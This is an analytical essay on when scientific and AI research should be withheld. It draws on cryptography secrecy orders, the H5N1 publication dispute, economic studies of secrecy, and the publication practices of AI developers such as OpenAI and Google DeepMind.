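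The government legally compelled George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an invention secret. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on his encryption device. Six months later he received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act. He could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases attracted protests and wide press coverage, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

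The NSA also tried to influence which research the government funded. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF) about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method. He warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and proposed that both men talk to the NSA about funding instead. NSF funded them anyway. Adleman's grant required him to show NSF any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days before publishing. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to the same clause, and it and NSF agreed on different wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other researchers for comment, but it would not accept review as a condition of the grant.

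By then Congress was interested as well. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a December 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, treats invention secrecy, cryptography and nuclear "restricted data" as parts of one problem.

The same year, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group had no security clearances, so it couldn't assess how much secrecy the agency needed, and it eventually accepted the need as a working assumption. It rejected compulsory review and recommended a trial of voluntary review.

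Under the scheme, authors could send the NSA a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals did not have to take part, and they could ignore the result.

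Davida was the only member to vote against the proposal. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, both of which it resolved to the authors' satisfaction. That is a good record, but the agency had asked for very little, and none of the cases Wallerstein counted involved a result that the NSA badly wanted to stop and an author badly wanted to publish. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through because journals and security reviewers read manuscripts at the same time. Arguably one had already appeared in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography.

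The scheme did not end the conflict. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged it a failure and called for legislation. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists review clauses in research contracts and the NSA's review of papers for open meetings among the things that had caused conflict between academic and government cryptographers. By the 1990s the main dispute was about compulsory export licences, as in the Bernstein and Junger cases.

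### Bird flu, 2011–2012

About half of the people with confirmed H5N1 bird flu have died, although doctors probably miss many milder cases. The virus rarely passes from one person to another. Two teams with US funding wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

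The editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the work. NIH passed it to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which can only advise. In 2005 the board had supported publishing two papers on the 1918 influenza virus. This time it voted unanimously to recommend that both teams leave out the details others would need to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan under which authorised researchers would still have received the full details.

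Both teams reluctantly agreed. In January 2012 influenza researchers also declared a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.

But no mechanism existed for deciding who would receive the full papers. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* insisted that researchers who protect the public needed the details. Holding back publication also exposed the manuscripts to American and Dutch export controls, because they were no longer due to become freely available. When the board met again in March, foreign experts at the meeting needed special licences from both governments to read the new versions. They saw only paper copies and had to give them back, according to WGBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012).

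At that meeting the board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. The majority thought knowledge of the mutations might improve surveillance of the virus in nature. They also pointed out that countries cooperate against pandemics on the understanding that information is shared freely. Enemark (2017) reports in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* that a third of the members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The dissenters thought someone could misuse it soon, and doubted surveillance was good enough to spot such a virus before it spread.

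Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, according to MDedge's *H5N1 Flu Papers Published, but Moratorium Continues*. The pause in research, planned for 60 days, lasted a year, until January 2013. So the request to the authors delayed the papers by about six months but did not stop the methods from being published.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's paper came out second because the Dutch government would not let him send it to *Science* without an export licence. The virus was on the European Union's control list, and officials saw the licence as their only legal instrument. Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison or a €78,000 fine for publishing without one, and he applied under protest. The Dutch government (2012) told parliament that the minister, Henk Bleker, had granted the licence on 27 April 2012, four days after a meeting of international experts.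 Enemark notes that under the EU rules Bleker could only allow full publication or forbid it.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence, citing the European exemptions for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. The judges reasoned that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods, and that the willingness of *Science* to publish the paper showed it was new. They also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal. They said researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, because the Netherlands had a duty under a United Nations resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons. Similar studies in the future would therefore also need a licence, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing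 H5N1 findings*.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in the summer of 2015 (published accounts date the ruling to 18 June, 22 June or 15 July). The judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had applied for and received a licence, and so had suffered no damage. They concluded that the Haarlem court should never have ruled on the substance. They did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the manuscript had needed a licence.

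Dutch officials presented the outcome as a vindication, and the government assured parliament that the ruling left the export-control system in place. The ruling abolished no rule, but it removed the only judgment confirming that the export-control rule covered a scientific paper. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, complained of a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis. In an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he said most people assumed that scientists still had to apply for a licence. A scientist who disagreed would have to go to court before applying, or publish without a licence and risk prosecution.

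### US policy since the bird flu papers

US officials have since focused mostly on deciding which experiments receive federal money. The White House suspended new grants for some research on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014, and several oversight policies followed. The latest was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but a day earlier President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 28 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers seven ways of making a biological agent more dangerous, where the consequences for society could be serious. If a project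 might fall into this category, an independent body must review it before an agency funds it. Such work remains suspended until that body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, which is due by January 2027. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the old rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on the possible consequences of the research. For publication, the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review. Some infectious-disease experts object to the funding ban because they fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

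### When voluntary review held

The two attempts to keep fission research secret make the best comparison, because many of the same people took part in both and only the second worked.

| Episode | Researchers involved | Did they share the fear? | Who reviewed | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A handful of laboratories in several countries | Some did | Nobody; the authors were to agree among themselves | After the first French paper |
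| Fission, 1940 | American laboratories | Most did, with France falling | A committee of physicists | Before printing, but after the neptunium letter |
| Cryptography, from 1980 | A few dozen people | They accepted it as an assumption | The NSA, with an appeal to an outside majority | On submission to a journal |
| Bird flu, 2011–2012 | Two teams | Experts disagreed | A government advisory board | After a public announcement |

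A small field helps a pact succeed, but a single refusal can still make it fail. In early 1939 only two groups in the world were doing the decisive experiment on neutrons, and the pact failed because one of them refused.

The war probably made the biggest difference. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". In the bird flu case, by contrast, scientists disagreed about whether the greatest danger came from terrorists, a laboratory accident or the natural virus, and the advisory board was divided too. A code of conduct could not settle the matter either. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code, had consulted the code when he began, and was convinced that his work complied.

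It also mattered who was asking. Szilard, who had no job, wrote to the French about the 1939 plan. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. Breit, who asked editors to send manuscripts to other physicists, was a respected physicist with a seat on the National Research Council. The cryptographers' appeal committee served a similar purpose by giving outsiders a majority over the NSA's appointees. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent independent commission to advise Dutch scientists on dual-use research. In October 2014 the government rejected the idea, saying its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government.

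Protecting the authors' credit was useful but did not guarantee agreement. Both fission plans preserved the original date of a discovery, which is the basis for credit under the priority rule, but the French still refused the first plan.

Finally, the review has to come before the result is public. Breit's committee could do nothing about the number of neutrons per fission, which had been in print for a year. The bird flu board was asked for advice only after Fouchier had described his result at a conference. Van der Bruggen and his colleagues at the Dutch academy recommended starting review at the funding stage and continuing it throughout the project, because results can surprise the people who produce them. Officials had looked at Fouchier's project years earlier, when NIH agreed to fund it, and his laboratory had upgraded its safety level to do the work. But those checks covered how to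 contain the virus and didn't settle what to do with the paper if the experiment succeeded.

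## Does holding research back reduce harm, and what does it cost?

The advisory board on the bird flu papers had to weigh the risk that a list of mutations would help someone make a dangerous virus against the chance that it would help others recognise one in nature. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out what determines whether publishing such research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent harm. They were writing about AI, shortly after OpenAI held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

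They ask only whether publishing a piece of research will lead to more or less misuse of it. They set aside the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A laboratory that expects its paper to cause some misuse might therefore still be right to publish it.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication doesn't help attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. It also doesn't help attackers who can't use the knowledge. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or tacit knowledge. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

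Which attackers a publication helps depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had come close to finding it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A developer that publishes a paper but keeps the weights therefore hinders less well-funded attackers and does little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

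It is hard to know what attackers would have discovered without published research. German physicists mismeasured carbon in 1940 even though they had the skill and motive to get it right.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. How much publication helps them also depends on how many people will start working on a fix once they hear of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get that fix to everyone who needs it. Sometimes a paper helps defenders mainly by warning them of a weakness. The warning helps a lot if the weakness was one of many that nobody had noticed, but very little if the technology had only one obvious misuse.

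### Why software flaws are unusual

Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix removes it completely. Many programs then update themselves over the internet, and a website fix takes effect at once. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe think these facts make a reasonable case for publishing flaws, at least after the software's maker has had time to prepare a fix.

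The case for publishing flaws is weaker for locks. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could work out the master key that opens all of them. He saw no simple and complete remedy except giving up master keys, which are useful, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze came from computer security, where publishing was normal, and both sides were following habits that suited their own trades.

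Nuclear weapons are even less like software. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can take a person's place in ordinary social life. They give the example of criminals who committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can remove and most of us wouldn't want to lose.

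Software that detects fake voices may not solve the problem, because an attacker can train a system to evade it. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that after their detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch unless they trained the detector on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical, because a telephone company might have to monitor everybody's calls and would sometimes flag real people.

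The defenders may also have had the knowledge already. If the fakes appear on Facebook, Facebook has to stop them, and it employs many AI researchers who could have made the same discovery.

The two authors tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from comparisons and don't count actual incidents, so their conclusion is more a reason for caution than a finding. Their argument also applies better to fake voices and fake text than to the flaw-finding models of 2026, because defenders can repair the flaws those models find. Still, publishing such a model is very different from publishing one flaw, because the model may find hundreds. Defenders who have the model can find the same flaws as attackers, but they need to repair nearly all of them because an attacker needs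 only one that works. Which side gains more from publication therefore probably depends on how fast maintainers can make repairs and users can install them.

### A small model of the balance

A formula can bring these factors together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

change in harm = (1 − cA) × a − (1 − cD) × d

Here *a* is the harm that attackers could add if they had the knowledge, and *d* is the harm that defenders could prevent with it. The attackers' ability to use the knowledge is part of *a*, and the quality and reach of any fix are part of *d*. *cA* and *cD* are the chances that attackers and defenders, respectively, will get the knowledge without the publication. A positive result means publication increases harm.

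| Case | a | cA | d | cD | Harm added | Harm prevented | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | 100 | 0.8 | 60 | 0.1 | 20 | 54 | −34 |
| A way to imitate voices | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 80 | 9 | +71 |

Attackers could do as much damage with the flaw as with the voice method. Publishing the flaw reduces harm because attackers would probably have found it anyway and defenders can fix it. Publishing the voice method increases harm because attackers probably wouldn't have found it on their own and defenders can't fix the problem it creates.

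The first result depends heavily on *cD*. If the company that makes the software would almost certainly have found the flaw itself, so that *cD* is 0.9, publication prevents only 6 units of harm instead of 54, and the change becomes +14. The second result is more robust, since *cA* would have to rise above 0.91 before publication reduced harm.

Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard a common defense of publication, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would want the whole field to do, so *cA* should cover only what attackers can discover themselves or get from one another.

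The formula shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that another laboratory will publish the voice method, which would inform attackers and defenders alike. Both terms shrink to a tenth, so the net harm falls from +71 to +7.1. Publishing is still harmful on balance, but the harm looks small. A laboratory that values the credit at 10 units would now publish, though it would have withheld the method at 71. If every laboratory reasons this way, the method will be published and the full 71 units of harm will follow.

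Much of the disagreement over restricting AI research is about *cA*. Whittlestone and Ovadya call this a disagreement over efficacy, and distinguish it from disagreements over how bad the risks are and over what the future will need. Someone thinking about future needs may consider a paper harmless and still want it reviewed, so that the field has working review habits before it produces something more harmful.

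Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI paper, and it is hard to choose what to measure. Critics of OpenAI's caution said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful to propagandists, but researchers soon built models that could write text to fit a given headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise judging the family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to. This makes *a* larger and much more speculative. As in the *Progressive* case, even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else.

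### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

A trick that makes training cheaper is of little use to a forger, so its harm under the formula would be near zero. But the trick might let a careless developer catch up with a careful one. Shevlane and Dafoe leave these indirect effects aside, but they are the main subject of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017). Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as promptly as practicable.

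In the near term he favours "pretty much any form of increased openness". Copying code costs almost nothing, so giving it away spreads the benefits of existing techniques. The medium term is harder to judge because openness affects how much companies invest. If one developer alone becomes more open, progress probably speeds up. A rule that made every developer open might slow progress by reducing what companies can earn from new ideas, or speed it up by sparing them from duplicating one another's work. Even under such a rule, a company could still profit from its head start, sell services around free software, and hire researchers who want to publish.

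Bostrom worries about the last stages before someone builds an AI far more capable than people. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so they will be close together. Suppose making the system safe takes six months after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still come first, but one with a month's lead will lose to any competitor who skips it. Developers would face the same choice over a safety measure that made the system slower. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will take the risk.

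He also sees long-term advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders help with safety. Outsiders may be especially useful because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about how well it performs, which they see every day.

The balance of these effects depends partly on whose welfare counts. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits of advanced AI sooner, because nearly one per cent of them die each year. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding a catastrophe, and therefore about the race. Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and they differ for each kind of openness.

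| What developers are open about | Bostrom's verdict | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good now, dangerous near the end | Spreads benefits early, tightens the race later |
| Safety methods | Good, if little else leaks out with them | More people can work on controlling AI |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may hurry |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

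The first row suggests a compromise in which developers publish freely for now and stop when the danger grows. Bostrom points out that one of the main reasons for openness is to assure everyone that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI, and a developer that can stop publishing at any time doesn't provide that assurance. Developers would also have to recognise the right moment to stop, possibly while competitors insisted that it had not come.

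The condition attached to the row on safety methods is hard to meet, even though that row looks like the easiest to act on. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both easier to control and a better product, so publishing it helps every competitor on both counts. Bostrom doesn't assess model weights separately. Releasing them would seem to tighten a race more than publishing a paper does, because it gives competitors the result of an expensive training run as well as the idea behind it.

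### What secrecy costs other inventors

Bostrom's account of the medium term relies on economic research that he calls inconclusive. Studies of patents and laboratory mice give firmer evidence on what happens when research stays secret or becomes available sooner, but more of that evidence concerns the drawbacks of secrecy than the harm it prevents.

The largest experiment in secrecy took place in the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued under a law of July 1940, a forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act. The office imposed them on more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, for inventions as varied as radar and synthetic materials. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. A recommendation from any one of four advisory agencies was enough for an order, and inventors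 could not appeal. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, roughly three-quarters of the total, and linked them to the records of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. This let him compare firms and fields that received many secrecy orders with those that received few. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose inventions stayed secret after the war.

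Firms with many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The effects were strongest among firms not doing war research for the government, and weaker among large firms. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for long periods, and Gross attributes this to a missing generation of inventions that would have built on them. At the chemical company Du Pont, he found signs that the orders, while in force, kept inventions off the market.

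Gross found good evidence that the secrecy orders kept information from the public. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war was over. This doesn't show whether Germany or Japan had the same information from other sources, or what they would have done with it.

Only some of this evidence applies to AI. A firm under a secrecy order lost its patent and often its product, whereas an AI developer that withholds a paper can keep selling access to the model. The effects on firms are a better guide to what happens when a government stops a release, as with the US letter of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models, than to what happens when a developer withholds a paper. The loss of follow-on inventions is more relevant, because AI researchers also can't build on results they never see. Patents are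 an imperfect measure of invention, though, since firms that feared another order may have kept inventing without applying for them.

A peacetime change in patent law let economists test the effect of less secrecy. The Patent Office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 to be published 18 months after filing, unless the applicant gave up foreign protection. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, which they thought would harm inventors.

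Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with "twin" applications for the same inventions in Europe. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the new US law affected only the US twin. Because both twins cover the same invention, its quality can't explain a difference that appears between them after the law.

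After the change, US patents received 14.7 per cent more citations from later patents over ten years, and the first few citations came 25 to 29 per cent sooner. Very similar inventions became less common and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that firms wasted less effort duplicating one another's work. Firms whose patents had been slowest to appear gained most from the law. They raised their research spending by about 4 per cent for every 16 months that the law brought publication forward.

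The size of the delay is less certain. Hegde and colleagues estimated the law's effect at about two years in their working paper and at a year and a half in the version published in 2023. The comparison probably understates the value of publication, because anyone could already read the European twin. When they used Japanese twins, which fewer American inventors could read, the effect was larger.

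These results are strong evidence that withholding technical information for a year or two slows down the people who would build on it. But the rise in research spending after the new patent law gives little reason to expect AI companies to invest more if they were required to publish. Inventors who published early under that law could still get a patent and claim royalties from people who used the invention in the meantime. An AI developer that publishes a training method often has no such protection, and rivals may adopt it within weeks.

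Both studies deal with information, whereas AI researchers often complain that they can read about a model but can't get hold of it. Biologists had the same problem with genetically engineered mice in the 1990s. Anyone could read the papers describing the OncoMouse and another family of mice, but DuPont controlled the rights and set terms that many academics found onerous. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont reached agreements with the National Institutes of Health that gave academic researchers much easier access.

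*Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray and four co-authors, compares later citations of papers that introduced the affected mice with citations of papers on other engineered mice, which the agreements did not cover. After the agreements, papers on the affected mice received significantly more citations. Much of the increase came from researchers who took the work in new directions, so restricted access had been reducing the variety of research as well as the amount.

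Of the three, this study is closest to the case of model weights, because the papers were public all along and only access to the research tool changed. It suggests that a technical report is a poor substitute for the model it describes. Withholding the weights may hinder AI research less, since hosted access allows a good deal of research without them. But mice that develop cancer can't be used as weapons, so wider access to them posed no security risk to weigh against the benefit.

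There is little direct evidence on AI. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic effects of releasing weights, so they relied on related cases, such as a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy. They also say that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but that this doesn't prove safety because the models keep improving.

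### How much time does withholding buy?

If other developers soon release something equivalent, withholding a model delays both its harms and its benefits without preventing either. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

The estimate uses an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which it would have roughly matched the best model of any kind. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out with open weights in April 2026 and scored 151.6. On score alone, it falls between OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 that November.

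The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, with a likely range of 7 to 11. The lag in months depends heavily on what counts as a match. Epoch AI counted an open model as a match unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, and its *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The four-month estimate may well be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

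How much a delay of four to six months helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. Many software flaws can be repaired in that period, so it makes sense to give defenders a head start with a model that finds them, but it is very little time to teach a population to distrust familiar voices. Suppose the 71 units of harm in the second case would build up evenly over two years. If everyone gets an equivalent method four months later anyway, withholding the method prevents about 12 of those units, or more if defenders use the delay to prepare.

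The lag doesn't measure how much time a developer gains by withholding one paper, because much of it may have nothing to do with secrecy. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as the developer Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, an open model that came out nearly six months later and scored slightly lower. Even if OpenAI had published every detail of GPT-5, other developers would still have needed the computers to train a model like it.

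The lag also reflects current conditions, in which some developers publish and others don't. Companies that release open models read published papers, hire people who have worked elsewhere, and may train their own models on the answers of closed ones, a practice known as distillation. The lag could be much longer if all of that stopped. So the length of the lag, short or long, doesn't show whether withholding research works.

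A single paper may matter much more or much less than the average. If it describes one improvement among hundreds, rivals may reach the same score without it. If it describes a new kind of attack, an open model could match the closed one on the index and still be unable to carry out the attack. A particular attacker may also get the ability earlier or later than the date on which the public can download a comparable model. A well-funded state may have it sooner, and a small-time criminal may still need someone else to turn the weights into a convenient tool.

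To measure the effect of withholding a paper, someone would have to take similar results, some published and some withheld, and compare how long outsiders took to reach each one. Gross could study secret inventions because the government kept records of its secrecy orders and later lifted the orders. Researchers could try the same for AI if developers recorded when they finished each result they withheld and released those dates once the secrecy ended.

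## How do AI developers decide what to publish?

AI developers don't publish lists of the results they hold back. Outsiders have to infer how developers decide what to publish, using policy statements, what employees tell reporters, and what published papers leave out. Since about 2023, most large developers have become less open, citing competition, safety, or both.

### From the Transformer to GPT-4

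In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. The paper explained the design well enough for competitors to build their own, and the team also released code. The AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla calls the paper a classic cautionary tale for companies, saying that Google patented parts of the technology but nobody pays Google for it (Xu, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*).

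Google's openness was normal at the time. Large technology companies had spent a decade luring academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. But in a private e-mail of January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI told the public to expect less publishing as safety and security concerns grew. It released Sutskever's e-mail in 2024, after Elon Musk, another founder, sued it.

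OpenAI used to describe its models in detail, even when it delayed releasing them, as with GPT-2. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), its number of layers, the computation used in training and the mix of texts it learned from. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did include test results, a long account of risks, and a demonstration that OpenAI could predict some of the model's performance from much smaller training runs. OpenAI also said it planned to show further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure.

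Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge the same week that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said he expected that to change, and he called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake.

His ranking fits the list of omissions. A criminal who wants to write fraudulent e-mails gains almost nothing from knowing how many layers GPT-4 has. Only those with enough money and computers to train a similar model could use that information, and most of them were OpenAI's competitors. Keeping it from them may also be safer, since Bostrom's careless developer might use it to catch up with a careful one. But if that is right, secrecy serves both a company's commercial interest and its duty to the public, which is a good reason to want more evidence for the argument.

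The success of ChatGPT, launched a few months before GPT-4, changed how companies across the industry decided what to publish. Semafor reported that by early 2024 leading companies were asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google had reviewed its researchers' papers for years before ChatGPT, and for more than potential abuse. Reuters reported in 2020 that it had added a check for "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone about its technology. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported much tighter rules at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Its sources were seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

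*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish, and that some papers had to wait six months. The embargo applied to papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers blocked other papers entirely, including work with sensitive details about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the laboratory also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. However, a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers on security flaws and gives the affected developer time to fix them.

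Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." In response, DeepMind did not deny that competition played a part, but said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

The six-month embargo protects a technical lead, as in the invented company's calculation, and readers eventually get the paper. Refusing to publish a comparison in which Gemini loses protects Google's reputation instead, since the comparison is of little use to anyone building a rival model. It also biases the published record, because readers who see only the favourable comparisons will overrate the model without knowing that anything is missing.

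Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, so it falls outside the embargo on generative-AI papers as the Financial Times described it. But she had some grounds for worry, because DeepMind left out the code when it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, and academics waited until November to get it.

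### Did the rules drive researchers away?

If scientists accept lower pay for the right to publish, as Stern found, a company that takes that right away should lose some of its staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures that fit this prediction. In the spring of 2023 DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring two. Its share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. The founder of Zeki Data, which compiled the figures, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

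But current and former employees also told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some disliked having to build products, a complaint that would remain even if DeepMind published every paper.

Where the researchers went also suggests that wanting to publish was not their main reason for leaving. Of those who left in the previous year, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI, and neither company publishes its main training methods. A researcher who wanted above all to publish would more likely have gone to a university.

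Zeki's breakdown by field can't separate the effect of the embargo from the effect of higher pay elsewhere. DeepMind lost ground in language and multimodal models, where the embargo applied, and gained in robotics and machine learning for science. But competitors most want to hire specialists in language models, so higher pay would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare researchers in the same field whose papers the company did and did not delay. Zeki relied on public information about 20,900 people at ten companies, which can't show whose papers were delayed.

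### Counting papers and scoring disclosure

The July 2026 preprint *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* covers publications from 317 private AI companies that had been valued at over $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis of Stanford, who studies the reliability of research, counted a paper only if someone at the company was its first or corresponding author, which usually indicates a leading role. They found 2,077 such publications, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints.

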